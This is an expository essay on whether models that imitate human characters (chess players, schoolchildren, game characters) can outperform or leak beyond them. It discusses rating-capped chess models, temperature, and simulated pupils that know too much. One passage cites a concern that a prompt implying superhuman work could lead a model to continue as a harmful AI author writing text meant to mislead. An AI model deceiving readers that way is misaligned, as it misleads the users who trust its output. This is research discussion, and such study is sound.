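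When a model plays a detective, the character's limits depend largely on how the model solves the case. If it solves a poisoning by writing out the alibis one by one, as it learned to do from crime writers, human authors still supply the method, and the model works through the steps and keeps track of the details. If it infers the culprit in order to predict the name, the reasoning is its own. Christiano thought that help from written-out human methods would hardly matter in the limit, but that AI would transform the world well before then.

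Reinforcement learning has since complicated Yudkowsky's question. As McGoldrick points out in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (2026), a model trained this way also learns from sequences it produced itself. It can therefore learn to write steps that no human ever took. By 2024, a reviewer of Yudkowsky's post already thought that the limits of a model trained only on human text had become an academic question. The argument about prediction still applies to base models and to whatever an assistant keeps from pretraining.

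### Chess games that humans only typed

The LessWrong post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* made a related argument in 2022, that language models aren't limited to human ability just because people wrote the internet. Its example is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. If the training text includes many games between copies of Stockfish, a model can't predict the moves well unless it can play at Stockfish's level, even if a person typed in the games. A user could then get strong moves by starting a record of a game between two Stockfish engines and letting the model continue it.

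In this case, unlike the bookkeeper's sum, the faithful performance is superhuman. The typist's ability at chess is irrelevant because Stockfish is the effective author of the moves, as far as the text goes. The post suggests thinking of the internet as written by the entire universe, with humans as the parts that touch the keyboard. It claims only that "humans wrote all the text" doesn't prove a language model can't learn to play this well, not that one will.

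The example refutes that version of the ceiling claim, but not a more careful one. A model that imitates Stockfish perfectly plays only as well as Stockfish. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, titotal proposed removing the engine games and training a very advanced GPT on human games alone. The model would then learn to predict moves by modelling the psychology of a player like Magnus Carlsen at his best. That would require a brilliant understanding of chess, but the model would still lose badly to Stockfish.

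Tom Shlomi replied that texts often report an outcome before the events that led to it. If the training records name the winner first, a user can write that White wins and ask for the moves. To see how this helps, suppose human players in some position choose an ordinary move 80% of the time and go on to win 40% of those games. The other 20% of the time they choose a better move and win 80%. Among the games that White won, the better move appears with probability

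(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.33

So naming the winner raises the better move from 20% to 33%, and a similar gain at each turn adds up over a game. Shlomi thought a good enough predictor would play at a superhuman level this way. That seems too optimistic for a single label, because a winning move that almost no human would consider has a probability near zero with or without it. The label also makes Black more likely to blunder in the predicted game, and a real opponent may not make those mistakes. titotal conceded that a future GPT might beat the best human by matching the patterns of winning games, but pointed out that Stockfish doesn't depend on human games.

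### Asking for a text that no human could write

A prompt can name Stockfish because Stockfish exists and its games are in the training text. Sutskever thinks a prompt can also describe someone who doesn't exist. In *Ilya Sutskever* (2023), the podcaster Patel suggested to him that predicting text might only ever match human performance. Sutskever proposed asking the model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said the data of regular people. He argued that a model that predicts people well has learned how their thoughts and ideas produce what they do, so it should be able to extrapolate, to a decent degree but not indefinitely, to how someone with far greater mental ability would behave.

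For this to work, the model must take the description literally and be able to work out what such a person would say. Sutskever's answer addresses the second requirement. The first is a problem for a faithful predictor because ordinary people have often written about what a very wise person would do, and the advice they wrote was ordinary.

A comment on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* describes a prompt that introduces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, described as extensively verified by people. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was still unresolved when the comment appeared. The commenter thought it conceivable that the model would continue with a valid proof, even one that no human represented in its training text could have produced, if it seemed plausible that such a text would appear on the internet some day.

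Most people who announce a verified proof of an open problem are wrong or writing fiction, so the faithful continuation of such an announcement is a confident proof with a gap in it. The same difficulty arises in stricter formats such as Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean lets people state a theorem they haven't proved by writing "sorry" in place of the proof. Given only the statement of an open problem in Lean, an ideal imitator of humans would very often write "sorry".

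Shlomi noted that a good enough predictor, trained on texts that list a logical circuit's output before its input, could find solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. A theorem followed by its proof has the same form, as does a product followed by its factors. If the model predicted that a correct proof came next, it would have to search for one. This suggests why it is still tempting to ask for a verified proof, though Shlomi didn't expect any buildable model to have this ability in general.

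*Conditioning Predictive Models*, which suggested the prompt dated 2060, also considers how other evidence in a prompt could change a model's predictions. If a text seems beyond human ability, the most likely explanation may be that an AI wrote it. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against an AI author, and the prompt contains a lemma that an AI is 5,000 times as likely as a human to have found. The odds become 5 to 1 in favour. The model will then mostly predict what that AI would write next, and the paper raises the concern that the AI could have harmful aims. A user who wanted the work of a superhuman mathematician could get text meant to mislead the reader.

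With a prompt like this, even a faithful predictor is no longer limited by the human author, though it is still limited by its own ability. It may correctly infer that a superhuman AI wrote the first page but be unable to predict the second, just as a novelist can know that her scientist has proved the conjecture without being able to write the proof.

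## Chess players imitated by a model that outplays them

Chess ratings let researchers measure the strength of a model and of the players it imitates on the same scale. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, did this with three models that learned chess only from the games of fairly weak players. Two became much stronger than anyone whose games they had learned from. The improvement came from how a program chose moves from the models' predictions, not from any reward for winning.

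### Training under a rating cap

The games came from Lichess, a free chess site where people played about a billion games between January and October 2023. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. Each had 50 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny for a language model. Each model learned to predict the next character in games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and was given no board, rules or player ratings.

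To rate the models, Zhang and colleagues needed opponents of known strength. They set the chess engine Stockfish to three weakened levels and had it play several hundred games on Lichess against bots with established ratings. The three levels were rated 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of error between 45 and 59 points. Each model then played 100 games against each level. It had five tries to produce a legal move and lost the game if all five failed.

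When the program nearly always took the model's likeliest continuation, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, though the paper elsewhere puts the 1000 model at roughly 1450. The model capped at 1500 did not pass its cap. A player with a 500-point lead should score about 95 points out of 100, so the 1000 model would have beaten even the strongest players it learned from almost every time. The 1300 model's lead of about 200 points is less certain, because the models played a weakened engine, which makes mistakes that people don't, and never played people. The 1000 model's lead is far too large for the margins of error to explain.

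### Temperature

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how strictly a program follows a model's probabilities when it draws the next move or word. If the model gives a move the probability P, then at temperature τ the program plays it with probability

P(move)^(1/τ) / Σ P(m)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over every possible move *m*. At a temperature of 1 the formula changes nothing, and the program samples faithfully. Below 1, likely moves become likelier and unlikely ones rarer. Close to zero, the program always takes the likeliest move.

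Suppose a player has ten legal moves. She plays the best one 40% of the time and picks a move at random the other 60%. A random pick is the best move a tenth of the time, so she plays the best move with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, and each of the other nine with probability 0.06. A model that imitates her perfectly and samples at a temperature of 1 also plays the best move 46% of the time. That rate rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and approaches 100% as the temperature nears zero.

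This would work even if she moved at random 99% of the time. The best move would have a probability of 0.109 and each of the others 0.099, so it would still be the most likely. But a real model would have to learn that difference of one percentage point from examples, and could easily get it wrong.

When a model imitates many players instead of one, choosing the most likely move amounts to taking a vote among them. The model plays the most common move, even if fewer than half the players chose it.

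### Four propositions

Zhang and colleagues use *transcendence* for a case where a model trained on experts' behaviour scores higher than the best of those experts:

R(model) > maxᵢ R(expertᵢ)

Here R is the average reward over a set of test positions, such as the chance of winning after the chosen move. An "expert" is anyone who supplied training data, including a 700-rated player. They prove four propositions about when transcendence can happen:

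1. A model that samples faithfully never beats the best expert.
2. A low enough temperature beats the best expert if, and only if, always taking the likeliest answer does.
3. A low temperature beats a single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes answers at random.
4. A low temperature beats a group of experts who are each perfect in their own area and random elsewhere, provided that the test covers at least two of the areas.

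Faithful sampling fails because of the averaging formula, which here gives every expert the same weight. The proof assumes that each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. Specialists who mostly answer questions in their own field, like the poison and alibi specialists, violate this assumption.

The ten-move player is an expert who sometimes answers at random. The group of experts could be three players, one perfect in the opening, one in the middlegame and one in the endgame, who move at random in the other phases. With ten legal moves, an imitator of all three gives the best move a probability of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/10 = 0.40 in every phase, and each other move about 0.07. Each player also finds the best move 40% of the time over a whole game, but an imitator that always takes the most likely move plays perfectly.

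The propositions describe a learner with unlimited data, but almost every real game becomes unique after about fifteen moves. From then on, the training data doesn't show what many players did in the same position, so the network has to estimate what they would do. It must therefore have learned some chess even to filter out other people's mistakes.

### Where the extra strength comes from

Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the 1000 model had played at near-zero temperature and compared each move with 100 alternatives sampled at a temperature of 1. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. The low temperature raised that chance by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. In one position, White has pinned Black's rook against the queen, and every reply but one loses a lot of material. At a temperature of 1, the model samples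 moves in proportion to its predicted probabilities and sometimes picks a losing reply, but at a low temperature it picks the right one.

This fits the way weak players lose. They may play sensibly for thirty moves and then leave a piece where the opponent can take it. Different players do this at different moments, so the most popular move is usually safe.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to near zero raised the share of positions in which the model chose Stockfish's top move from 22.6% to 29.6%. This gain was still much smaller than in the ten-move example, where the ideal imitator went from 46% to 100%. Some of the shortfall is harmless, because many positions have several good moves. The rest presumably comes from the network's own errors and from mistakes that most weak players make.

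### Blunders that win the vote

In another position with ten legal moves, a tempting capture loses the queen. Suppose 55% of players make the capture, 35% find the best move and the remaining 10% are spread evenly over the other eight moves. The table shows how often an ideal imitator finds the best move here and in the earlier example.

| Temperature | Random mistakes | Shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
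| 1 | 46% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 14% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

When most players make the same mistake, lowering the temperature makes the imitator worse than the people it imitates.

Real players share some mistakes. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, describes nine models that predict the moves of Lichess players at ratings from 1100 to 1900. Each model plays above the rating it learned from, and the paper compares Maia 1100 to "a committee of 1100-rated players" whose idiosyncratic mistakes average out. But Maia predicts the exact move in more than a quarter of terrible blunders, such as leaving the queen to be taken, and in those cases averaging doesn't remove the mistake. In one position, the models predict that players will choose a tempting but wrong pawn move until they reach a rating of about 1500.

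Shared mistakes may also explain why the model capped at 1500 didn't pass its cap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. In support, they found that in positions that came up more than 100 times, players' choices varied most in the games capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500. This is suggestive, but positions that common come mostly from openings and endgames, and many games are lost in the middlegame.

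The small size of its network doesn't seem to be what kept the model capped at 1500 from playing much better than that. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) gave the three capped models further training on grandmasters' games, and did the same with a fourth model of equal size that had learned from Lichess games without a cap. The fourth model produced clearly stronger players than the capped models did.

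### Combining specialists and going beyond them

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish removing errors from two other ways an imitator can outperform its teachers, which they call skill selection and skill generalisation. They tested all three by training language models on statements about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts who each knew only some of the facts.

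An experiment on error removal, called skill denoising, used 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and were wrong about the rest in their own ways. A model imitating them was right more than 80% of the time when it always gave its most likely answer, but stayed close to 20% at a temperature of 1. On a typical question, the right answer is the most common one because about twenty experts agree on it, while the other eighty give many different wrong answers.

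Abreu and colleagues accept that people outside a field often share the same misconceptions, so a vote can give the wrong answer. *Skill selection* avoids the problem if people write mostly about what they know. A lawyer writes more about law than a cryptographer does, so a model that learns who tends to write about what will mostly learn its law from lawyers. In one test, each expert knew only 1% of the facts, but the model still became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they kept closely to their own subjects.

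Frisoni and colleagues trained ten small chess models, each on the games of one grandmaster, and joined the five strongest with a router, a component that selects which of them to rely on as the game develops. Against Stockfish's lowest level, the combination scored 15.0 percentage points higher than the model they had started from, while the best single grandmaster model scored 11.5 points higher. Models trained on random shares of the same games and joined in the same way did worse, so keeping each player's games together helped.

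The combination beat only the imitations, though, not the grandmasters themselves. Its training games had an average rating of 2,817, yet the ten separate models scored only between 58% and 66% against an engine at its weakest setting. They lost some games by making an illegal move. When a program ruled out illegal moves, the five strongest scored between 76% and 79%, still far below grandmaster level. Naming the character Magnus Carlsen doesn't improve its play much when the network is this weak.

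*Skill generalisation* is the closest case to a character working out something that none of its authors could. Suppose one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where the founder was born. Neither can say in which country the company's founder was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on 80,000 two-step facts of this kind that a single expert did know, then asked it questions that needed two experts. It answered 34% correctly, while simply guessing from how often names occur scored 20%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, such as the founder's name, its score rose to over 60%. Writing out the name splits the problem into two questions, each of which some expert can answer, so the model again only has to select the right expert.

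The model therefore gave correct answers that no expert could have given, by combining facts the experts already had. Abreu and colleagues say that their scheme doesn't cover *skill discovery*, which would presumably include finding a new method or idea. Zhang and colleagues, writing about chess, likewise say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert's reach.

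### Telling a model what rating to play at

A rating cap determines, before training begins, which players the model imitates. With other chess models, the user can choose the rating, much as a prompt can state a character's level of ability. The original Maia project, described in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), used a separate model for each rating band, and each model best predicted the moves of players near its band. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced these with a single model that takes the rating as an input and was trained on 169 million games.

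These models have become better at predicting people's moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which correctly predicts the move a person played 57.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model not designed for chess, is right 53.7% of the time.

Predicting a player's moves differs from matching that player's strength. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, tested this with Allie, a model trained on 91 million human games. Allie represents a rating as a mixture of two learned signals, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000, so a rating of 1500 is 60% of the 500 signal and 40% of the 3000 signal. Versions of Allie and the Maia models played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess.

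When Allie was set to its opponent's rating and sampled moves according to its predicted probabilities, it played at about 1134 against people rated around 1100, but at only 2136 against people rated around 2500. Setting it to 2500 and always taking the most likely move raised the latter figure to 2260, still about 240 points below the players it was imitating.

One version of Allie made up the difference by searching ahead through sequences of moves, using the model's own predictions of what people would play and who would win. It searched longer in positions where the model predicted that a person would think longer. This version played at a rating of 2528 against the same level of opponent, although the model had learned chess only from human games. However, because it chose moves by their expected result, it was no longer purely imitating people.

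*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) reports that adding search to the Maia models also made them better at predicting human moves. The benefit was greatest for players at or above the rating a model had learned from. Strong players probably calculate more, and a network that chooses moves without looking ahead can't fully reproduce the results of that calculation. So when Allie imitates a 2500-rated player without search, the limit is the model's ability, not the player's.

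A model can also be too strong for the character it plays. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) added a text reader to a powerful chess network so that users could request a rating in ordinary English. The choice of moves changed smoothly with the requested rating. But the training games included no ratings under 600, so when the requested rating was far below that, the model had no human examples to copy, and its play partly drifted back towards stronger moves. Siu and Istead think this probably came from the influence of the powerful network, which they had left unchanged.

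### What a model knows while it plays badly

A model that convincingly imitates a 1100-rated player might have lost access to its chess knowledge, or it might still have that knowledge but not act on it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined this question in Maia-2. They collected more than a million positions in which the model blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one.

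They first trained a *probe* for each of 172 chess concepts, such as whether an opponent is threatening a particular piece. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal activity whether the concept applies to the board. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating of the player being imitated. Maia-2 apparently represents a threat to its queen even when it is imitating a player who would overlook it.

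Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer of the network, which turns this internal activity into a choice of move. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained the layer only on the network's activity at the highest rating and used it at the lowest. Without retraining, amplifying the internal signals linked to a concept raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for signals chosen at random.

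This is good evidence that the weak player's mistakes come from how Maia-2 uses the information it has. Maia-2 resembles Yudkowsky's actress, who can reproduce another person's errors without being prone to them. But Jiao and colleagues chose positions Maia-2 could already solve at a high rating, and their concepts describe the current board, not what will happen several moves later. They also say their results don't establish the same for language models.

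### A detective at low temperature

The careless crime writers from the dinner-party example have their detective name the right guest 30% of the time. If their mistakes fall evenly on the other five guests, each of those guests is named 14% of the time. A detective who always names the most likely guest is then right every time, although none of her authors is nearly that accurate. If instead the same false clue misleads the writers, and 40% of them accuse the cook, the detective accuses the cook every time.

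In a language model, temperature acts on each word of the detective's speech, not directly on her conclusion. To take an actual vote, a user could generate 100 speeches at a temperature of 1 and count the names. About 30 speeches would name the right guest and about 14 would name each of the others. Lowering the temperature can also help with ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues tested language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages, and the models answered better at lower temperatures.

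A character played at low temperature can therefore perform better than the people it portrays, by a margin that depends on how varied their mistakes are. It is also a less faithful portrait, because one careless person's mistakes don't cancel out. Lowering the temperature never changes which answer the model gives the highest probability. If only 2% of crime writers would spot the decisive inference and most of the others would accuse the cook, a model that samples answers in those proportions will have the detective make the inference one time in fifty, but at a temperature near zero she will never make it.

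## School pupils played by models that know too much

Researchers also have language models play schoolchildren. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) explains that simulated pupils give teachers a low-risk way to try out a lesson. Test designers can also use them to see which questions are hard before any child sits the test. This only works if the simulated pupils make the mistakes that children make. Their stated level is far below the model's, so the model has to perform without showing its full ability. When a played character shows knowledge or skill that it isn't supposed to have, researchers call it *competence leakage*.

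Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, argue that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert habits shape its reasoning even when it plays a novice. But a model can keep knowledge without showing it. The chess model Maia-2, for example, blunders like a weak player while still representing the threat it fails to stop. Maia-2 learned from millions of games, though, and a general language model has presumably seen far fewer records of children's test answers.

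### A reading test for ten-year-olds

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, had models take a reading test that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had already taken. The pupils gave 71,789 answers to 750 questions about 156 short texts. Nearly all the questions were multiple choice or true-or-false. They prompted each model to answer as a typical fifth-grader of 10 or 11 would, and added that the student might not always answer correctly.

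Balog and Bakken split the pupils by class into two halves and compared the models with one half. The 1,198 pupils in that half answered 68.7% of their questions correctly. Six models each played 1,198 pupils facing the same questions and answered between 95.6% and 98.5% correctly. Two of the models scored about the same when the instructions were in Norwegian.

An average can hide a lot, so Balog and Bakken also compared the spread of individual scores, using the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. If P(s) is the share of real pupils with score *s*, Q(s) is the share of simulated ones, and M(s) is the average of the two, the divergence is

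½ Σ P(s) log₂(P(s)/M(s)) + ½ Σ Q(s) log₂(Q(s)/M(s))

The divergence is 0 when the two spreads of scores are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Suppose 20% of real pupils get low scores, 50% middling scores and 30% high scores. A simulated class in which everyone scores high has a divergence of 0.49. A class of guessers, with 70% low, 25% middling and 5% high, has a divergence of 0.21, because its scores vary.

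The same thing happened with the real data. The models' divergences from the pupils ranged from 0.634 to 0.773, while random guessing came closer, at 0.518. Two halves of the real pupil group differed by 0.006. Guessing scored only 0.378 on average, so it matched the pupils' average no better than the models did. But it better matched which questions pupils found hard, probably because pupils did worst on questions that asked them to tick every correct box, and those are also the hardest to guess.

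Leaked ability may not explain all of this gap. The models answered one question at a time, and on most questions a typical pupil's most likely answer is the right one, so a model that always gave that answer would score far above the pupils, as the chess imitators did at near-zero temperature. Balog and Bakken set the temperature at 0.7, which has a much smaller effect. On a true-or-false question that 69% of pupils get right, an ideal imitator would be right about 76% of the time at that setting. However, post-training may already have concentrated the models' probabilities on one answer.

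The instruction was also vague, because "may not always answer correctly" could mean a few mistakes or many. Balog and Bakken therefore told two of the models to play a below-average reader who gets about two questions in three right. This closed much of the gap for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, which came within 0.073 of the pupils' average, but Llama-3.3-70B hardly changed and stayed 0.277 above it.

### Taking the text away

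Balog and Bakken's remedy limits what the model can use. The model first reads the text and writes down a few facts. The program then removes the text, and the model answers from those facts alone. In one version, the model reads the text once and keeps four facts, a number based on research into how much people can hold in mind at once. In the other, it gets the question first and then scans the text for two relevant facts.

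| | Distance from pupils' average | Divergence of scores | Correlation with question difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other half of the real pupils | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.895 |
| Random guessing | 0.309 | 0.518 | 0.409 |
| Models told to act as a fifth-grader | 0.269–0.298 | 0.634–0.773 | 0.241–0.326 |
| Models that keep four facts | 0.031–0.129 | 0.086–0.188 | 0.224–0.377 |
| Models that keep two facts per question | 0.226–0.281 | 0.418–0.668 | 0.285–0.455 |

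Keeping four facts removed most of the gap in scores, but did much less to make the simulated pupils fail the same questions as real ones (last column). Scanning for two facts improved that match more, but left the scores far too high.

It also mattered little which facts the model kept. When the program picked four at random from a list of twelve that the model had written, the results were about as good. I think this means the remedy makes the test harder without making the reader any weaker. An adult who had to answer from four remembered facts would also get many questions wrong. Balog and Bakken claim only that restricting information brings the results closer to those of real pupils, not that it reproduces how a child reads.

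### Keeping up a mistake in conversation

*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examines conversations in which teachers practised on three simulated pupils, each with a detailed profile. Raphael, a third-grader, doesn't know how to borrow when he subtracts. In each column he takes the smaller digit from the larger, so he thinks 325 − 74 is 351. If a teacher takes 30 apples from 325 and asks how many are left, he should write the sum down and say 315. In one example the model answered 295, which is correct but out of character. The other two pupils were Cecilia, a first-grader who adds only by drawing circles and counting on from the first number, and Caleb, a fifth-grader who insists on checking all five properties of a mystery powder when fewer would identify it.

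Xu and colleagues studied 130 transcripts containing 3,339 utterances by simulated pupils. They chose transcripts in which human raters had found at least one violation of the pupil's profile, so the data can be used to describe the slips but not to estimate how often they happen. Leaked knowledge, such as Raphael's 295, made up 36.5% of the violations in the adding task, 66.9% in subtraction and 55.4% in science. Another 7.7%, 12.4% and 10.7%, respectively, were leaks of self-awareness, where a pupil noticed a misconception or learned from the teacher although the profile ruled this out. For example, Raphael once explained exactly what was wrong with his method.

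In the adding task, the two kinds of leak together account for at most 44% of the violations, so most violations must have been something else, such as a pupil failing at something the profile said she could do. GPT-4o played the pupil in that task, while GPT-5.3-chat did so in the other two tasks, so the difference between tasks may be partly due to the models.

Xu and colleagues then took moments at which GPT-5.3-chat had leaked and replayed them in four ways:

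1. The model saw only the teacher's last question, reworded if it made no sense alone.
2. The model received the earlier conversation as part of its instructions.
3. The model received the earlier conversation as a chat, with the pupil's lines presented as its own.
4. The model played the pupil from the beginning, while another model adjusted the teacher's lines to fit the new replies.

They replayed each case three times with each of five model set-ups. The share of GPT-5.3-chat's replies that violated the profile was as follows.

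| | Question alone | Conversation in instructions | Conversation as chat | Played from the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 61.7% | 90.0% | 88.3% | 70.0% |
| Mystery powder | 21.6% | 47.1% | 37.3% | 33.3% |

These rates are high partly because the model had already failed in every one of these situations. The rates also count any violation of the profile, not only a repeat of the original one. Four language models did the judging, and when people checked about 200 of the clearer verdicts, they agreed with 81%. That is enough agreement to trust the jump from 61.7% to 90.0%, but I wouldn't conclude much from the smaller differences.

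Xu and colleagues suggest that a conversation places conflicting demands on the model, since it has to keep the misconception while responding to a teacher who is questioning it. There may also be a simpler cause. In the second and third replays, the model reads Raphael's earlier lines, some of which may already be too clever for the pupil, and a model that continues text will tend to keep him that way. The lower rates when the model played him from the beginning fit this explanation.

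### Children aged one to six

An earlier study, *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2024), was more optimistic. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 played children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. In one of the two tasks, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard, and while he is out his mother moves it to a drawer. The child has to say where Maxi will look. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, because that is where the chocolate is, but from the age of four most children realise that Maxi will try the cupboard. In the other task, the child finds pencils in a candy box and has to say what a twin sister will expect to find inside.

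Older characters generally answered correctly more often and gave longer replies. Milička and colleagues concluded that models can play down their abilities to suit a character. But GPT-4 was often right about Maxi even when it played a one-year-old. One such character answered "Cup-cup! Choco!", which is the correct answer in baby talk. In another conversation, a model playing an expert who was playing a two-year-old gave the correct answer, "Cupboard!", but added a note that a child of this age wouldn't yet understand what Maxi knows.

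Milička and colleagues reached their favourable conclusion using an easier standard than the later studies. They checked whether performance rose with age, as it does in research on children. A model can meet that standard even if every child it plays is too clever. Balog and Bakken compared models with particular pupils on the same questions, and Xu and colleagues checked whether one pupil kept to one faulty method, in conversations that averaged nearly 38 turns for Raphael. The tasks also differ. Psychologists have written about Maxi's chocolate for decades, so a model's training data probably includes what three-year-olds say about it. The data is much less likely to show how ten-year-olds misunderstand a particular Norwegian text.

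Milička (2024) writes in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* that the earlier paper's title is shorthand for saying that people can set up a model to simulate characters with various abilities. The evidence supports that claim, but it doesn't show that each character has the ability it should.

### Whether more capable models play children better

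More capable models were less faithful in Balog and Bakken's study. GPT-5.4 scored 0.974 as a fifth-grader and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.958, and the two Gemini models differed in a similar way. But in Xu and colleagues' replays, more capable models generally violated the profile less often. More reasoning didn't reliably help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 did slightly better when it saw a single question, but slightly worse in the three replays that included a conversation.

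Xu and colleagues' choice of cases explains at most part of this. They replayed moments when GPT-5.3-chat had failed, which gives any other model an advantage over it but wouldn't make GPT-5.5 do better than GPT-4o.

I think the main reason is that the two studies gave models different kinds of instructions. Raphael's profile gives a rule for every column. To answer 315, a model has to apply the rule to new numbers and suppress the answer 295, and better models follow such instructions better. "Answer as a typical fifth-grader" contains no such rule, so a better model's stronger reading ability can show in its answers, with no definite instruction to limit it. The two studies had no model in common, so they don't test this explanation directly.

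Results from older models are mixed. Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, gave models a list of a weak maths student's difficulties, such as careless errors and counting on fingers. OpenAI's o1 still got 99.0% of the problems right, although its reasoning looked different from a strong student's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 99.0% to 74.0%, then to 27.0% when prompted to revise its answers to fit the part. Of two Llama models, the smaller dropped further at first (28.7 points against 12.3), but the larger dropped further after revision (41.9 against 29.0). So prompting can make some models perform far below their ability, though a score of 27.0% isn't necessarily realistic either.

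Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, had ten open models play American pupils at four skill levels, and used the results to predict how hard real pupils find 631 maths questions. Models that were worse at maths often predicted this better. Gemma-2-9B, which solved 72% of the questions, had correlations with the real results of 0.61 to 0.74, while Llama-3.3-70B solved 92% and did relatively poorly. But a small Llama model that solved 81% reached only about 0.43, while Gemma-3-27B, which solved 83%, stayed above 0.70 in every grade. A model's family seems to matter at least as much as its ability.

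A combination of the best models reached correlations of 0.75 to 0.82, but the simulated pupils' most popular wrong answer matched the real pupils' on only 31% to 47% of questions. With three wrong options to choose from, chance would give 33%.

### Predicting a pupil instead of playing one

The model's ability doesn't fully determine how well its pupils do. *HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used the same large model to play students on several tests. On a Brazilian school-leaving exam, real students averaged 0.39 and the played ones about 0.82. On maths questions for Chinese third-graders, real pupils averaged 0.83 and the played ones only about 0.50. A model that does so well on the exam could presumably solve most third-grade maths, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain the 0.50. It may have overacted, underestimating what a struggling eight-year-old can do. In both cases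 the error came from the model, and the real pupils' level had little influence.

Jiang and colleagues got much closer to real students' scores by having the model predict in the third person what a student would do next, including where a mistake was likely, instead of acting as the student. Another step turned the prediction into limits on the answer. The average on the Brazilian exam fell to 0.384, against 0.394 for the real students. When the model had the same description of the student but skipped the prediction, the average went back up to 0.802, so seeing each student's earlier answers doesn't by itself explain the drop.

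In one case from a real tutoring session, a student had to multiply out 3(*n* − 4) and wrote 3*n* − 4. Every role-playing version gave the correct answer, 3*n* − 12, while the predicting version reproduced the mistake. Knowing the right answer helps in predicting where a particular student will go wrong, as with Yudkowsky's actress.

### Too clever for a child

The model's ability can therefore override the level a prompt assigns to a character. This doesn't show that a character can be cleverer than its human author, because the people who wrote Raphael's profile can all subtract 30 from 325, and the researchers who wrote the fifth-grader prompt could answer nearly every question on the reading test. Human novelists also write children who are too wise for their age. If an adult had answered as the fifth-grader from the same short instruction, the result might well have been far above 0.687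 too.

One could object that the children are the human authors here, since the model is supposed to imitate their answers. In that case the models far exceeded their authors. But these models also learned from text that adults wrote, and post-training rewarded them for correct answers. The results are evidence against the idea that a prompt is enough to make such a model imitate children faithfully.

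Milička and colleagues generalized from their simulated children, arguing that a model prompted to simulate a human expert would not be superhuman because it would also simulate the expert's imperfections. The later studies weaken this argument, since the models often failed to reproduce their characters' imperfections. But the argument may still hold for experts, because a model can correct a ten-year-old's mistakes using what it learned from adults, whereas correcting an expert's mistakes may take knowledge or reasoning that no human has written down.

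## Game characters who repeat what they could not have heard

Characters in computer games can reveal facts they had no way to learn, just as a simulated pupil can subtract better than she should. Many games and simulations keep a record of each scene, listing who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks. They send this record to a language model that speaks for one character at a time, so the model receives information that the character lacks.

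*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Xiao Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a character who speaks no Spanish and overhears two mechanics say, in Spanish, that there is a mirror in the warehouse. When a companion asks what they said, the character answers that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse. The model's ability to understand Spanish has carried over to a character who lacks it. Psychologists call the human version of this problem the *curse of knowledge*, in which people find it hard to set aside what they know when they reason about someone who knows less.

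### Paired scenes and net use

A character who mentions a warehouse might just have made a lucky guess. Zhang therefore wrote every scene in two versions that differ only in the hidden fact. In one pair, the speaker says either that the glove is in the church or that the broom is in the stairwell. The measure, *net use*, is

share of replies that name the scene's own fact − share that name the other version's fact

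Suppose a character who knows nothing always guesses the church. That guess is right in the version where the church is the hidden fact and wrong in the other version, so the two cancel and net use is zero. If the character names the right object or place in 70% of replies and never names the one from the other version, net use is 70 percentage points.

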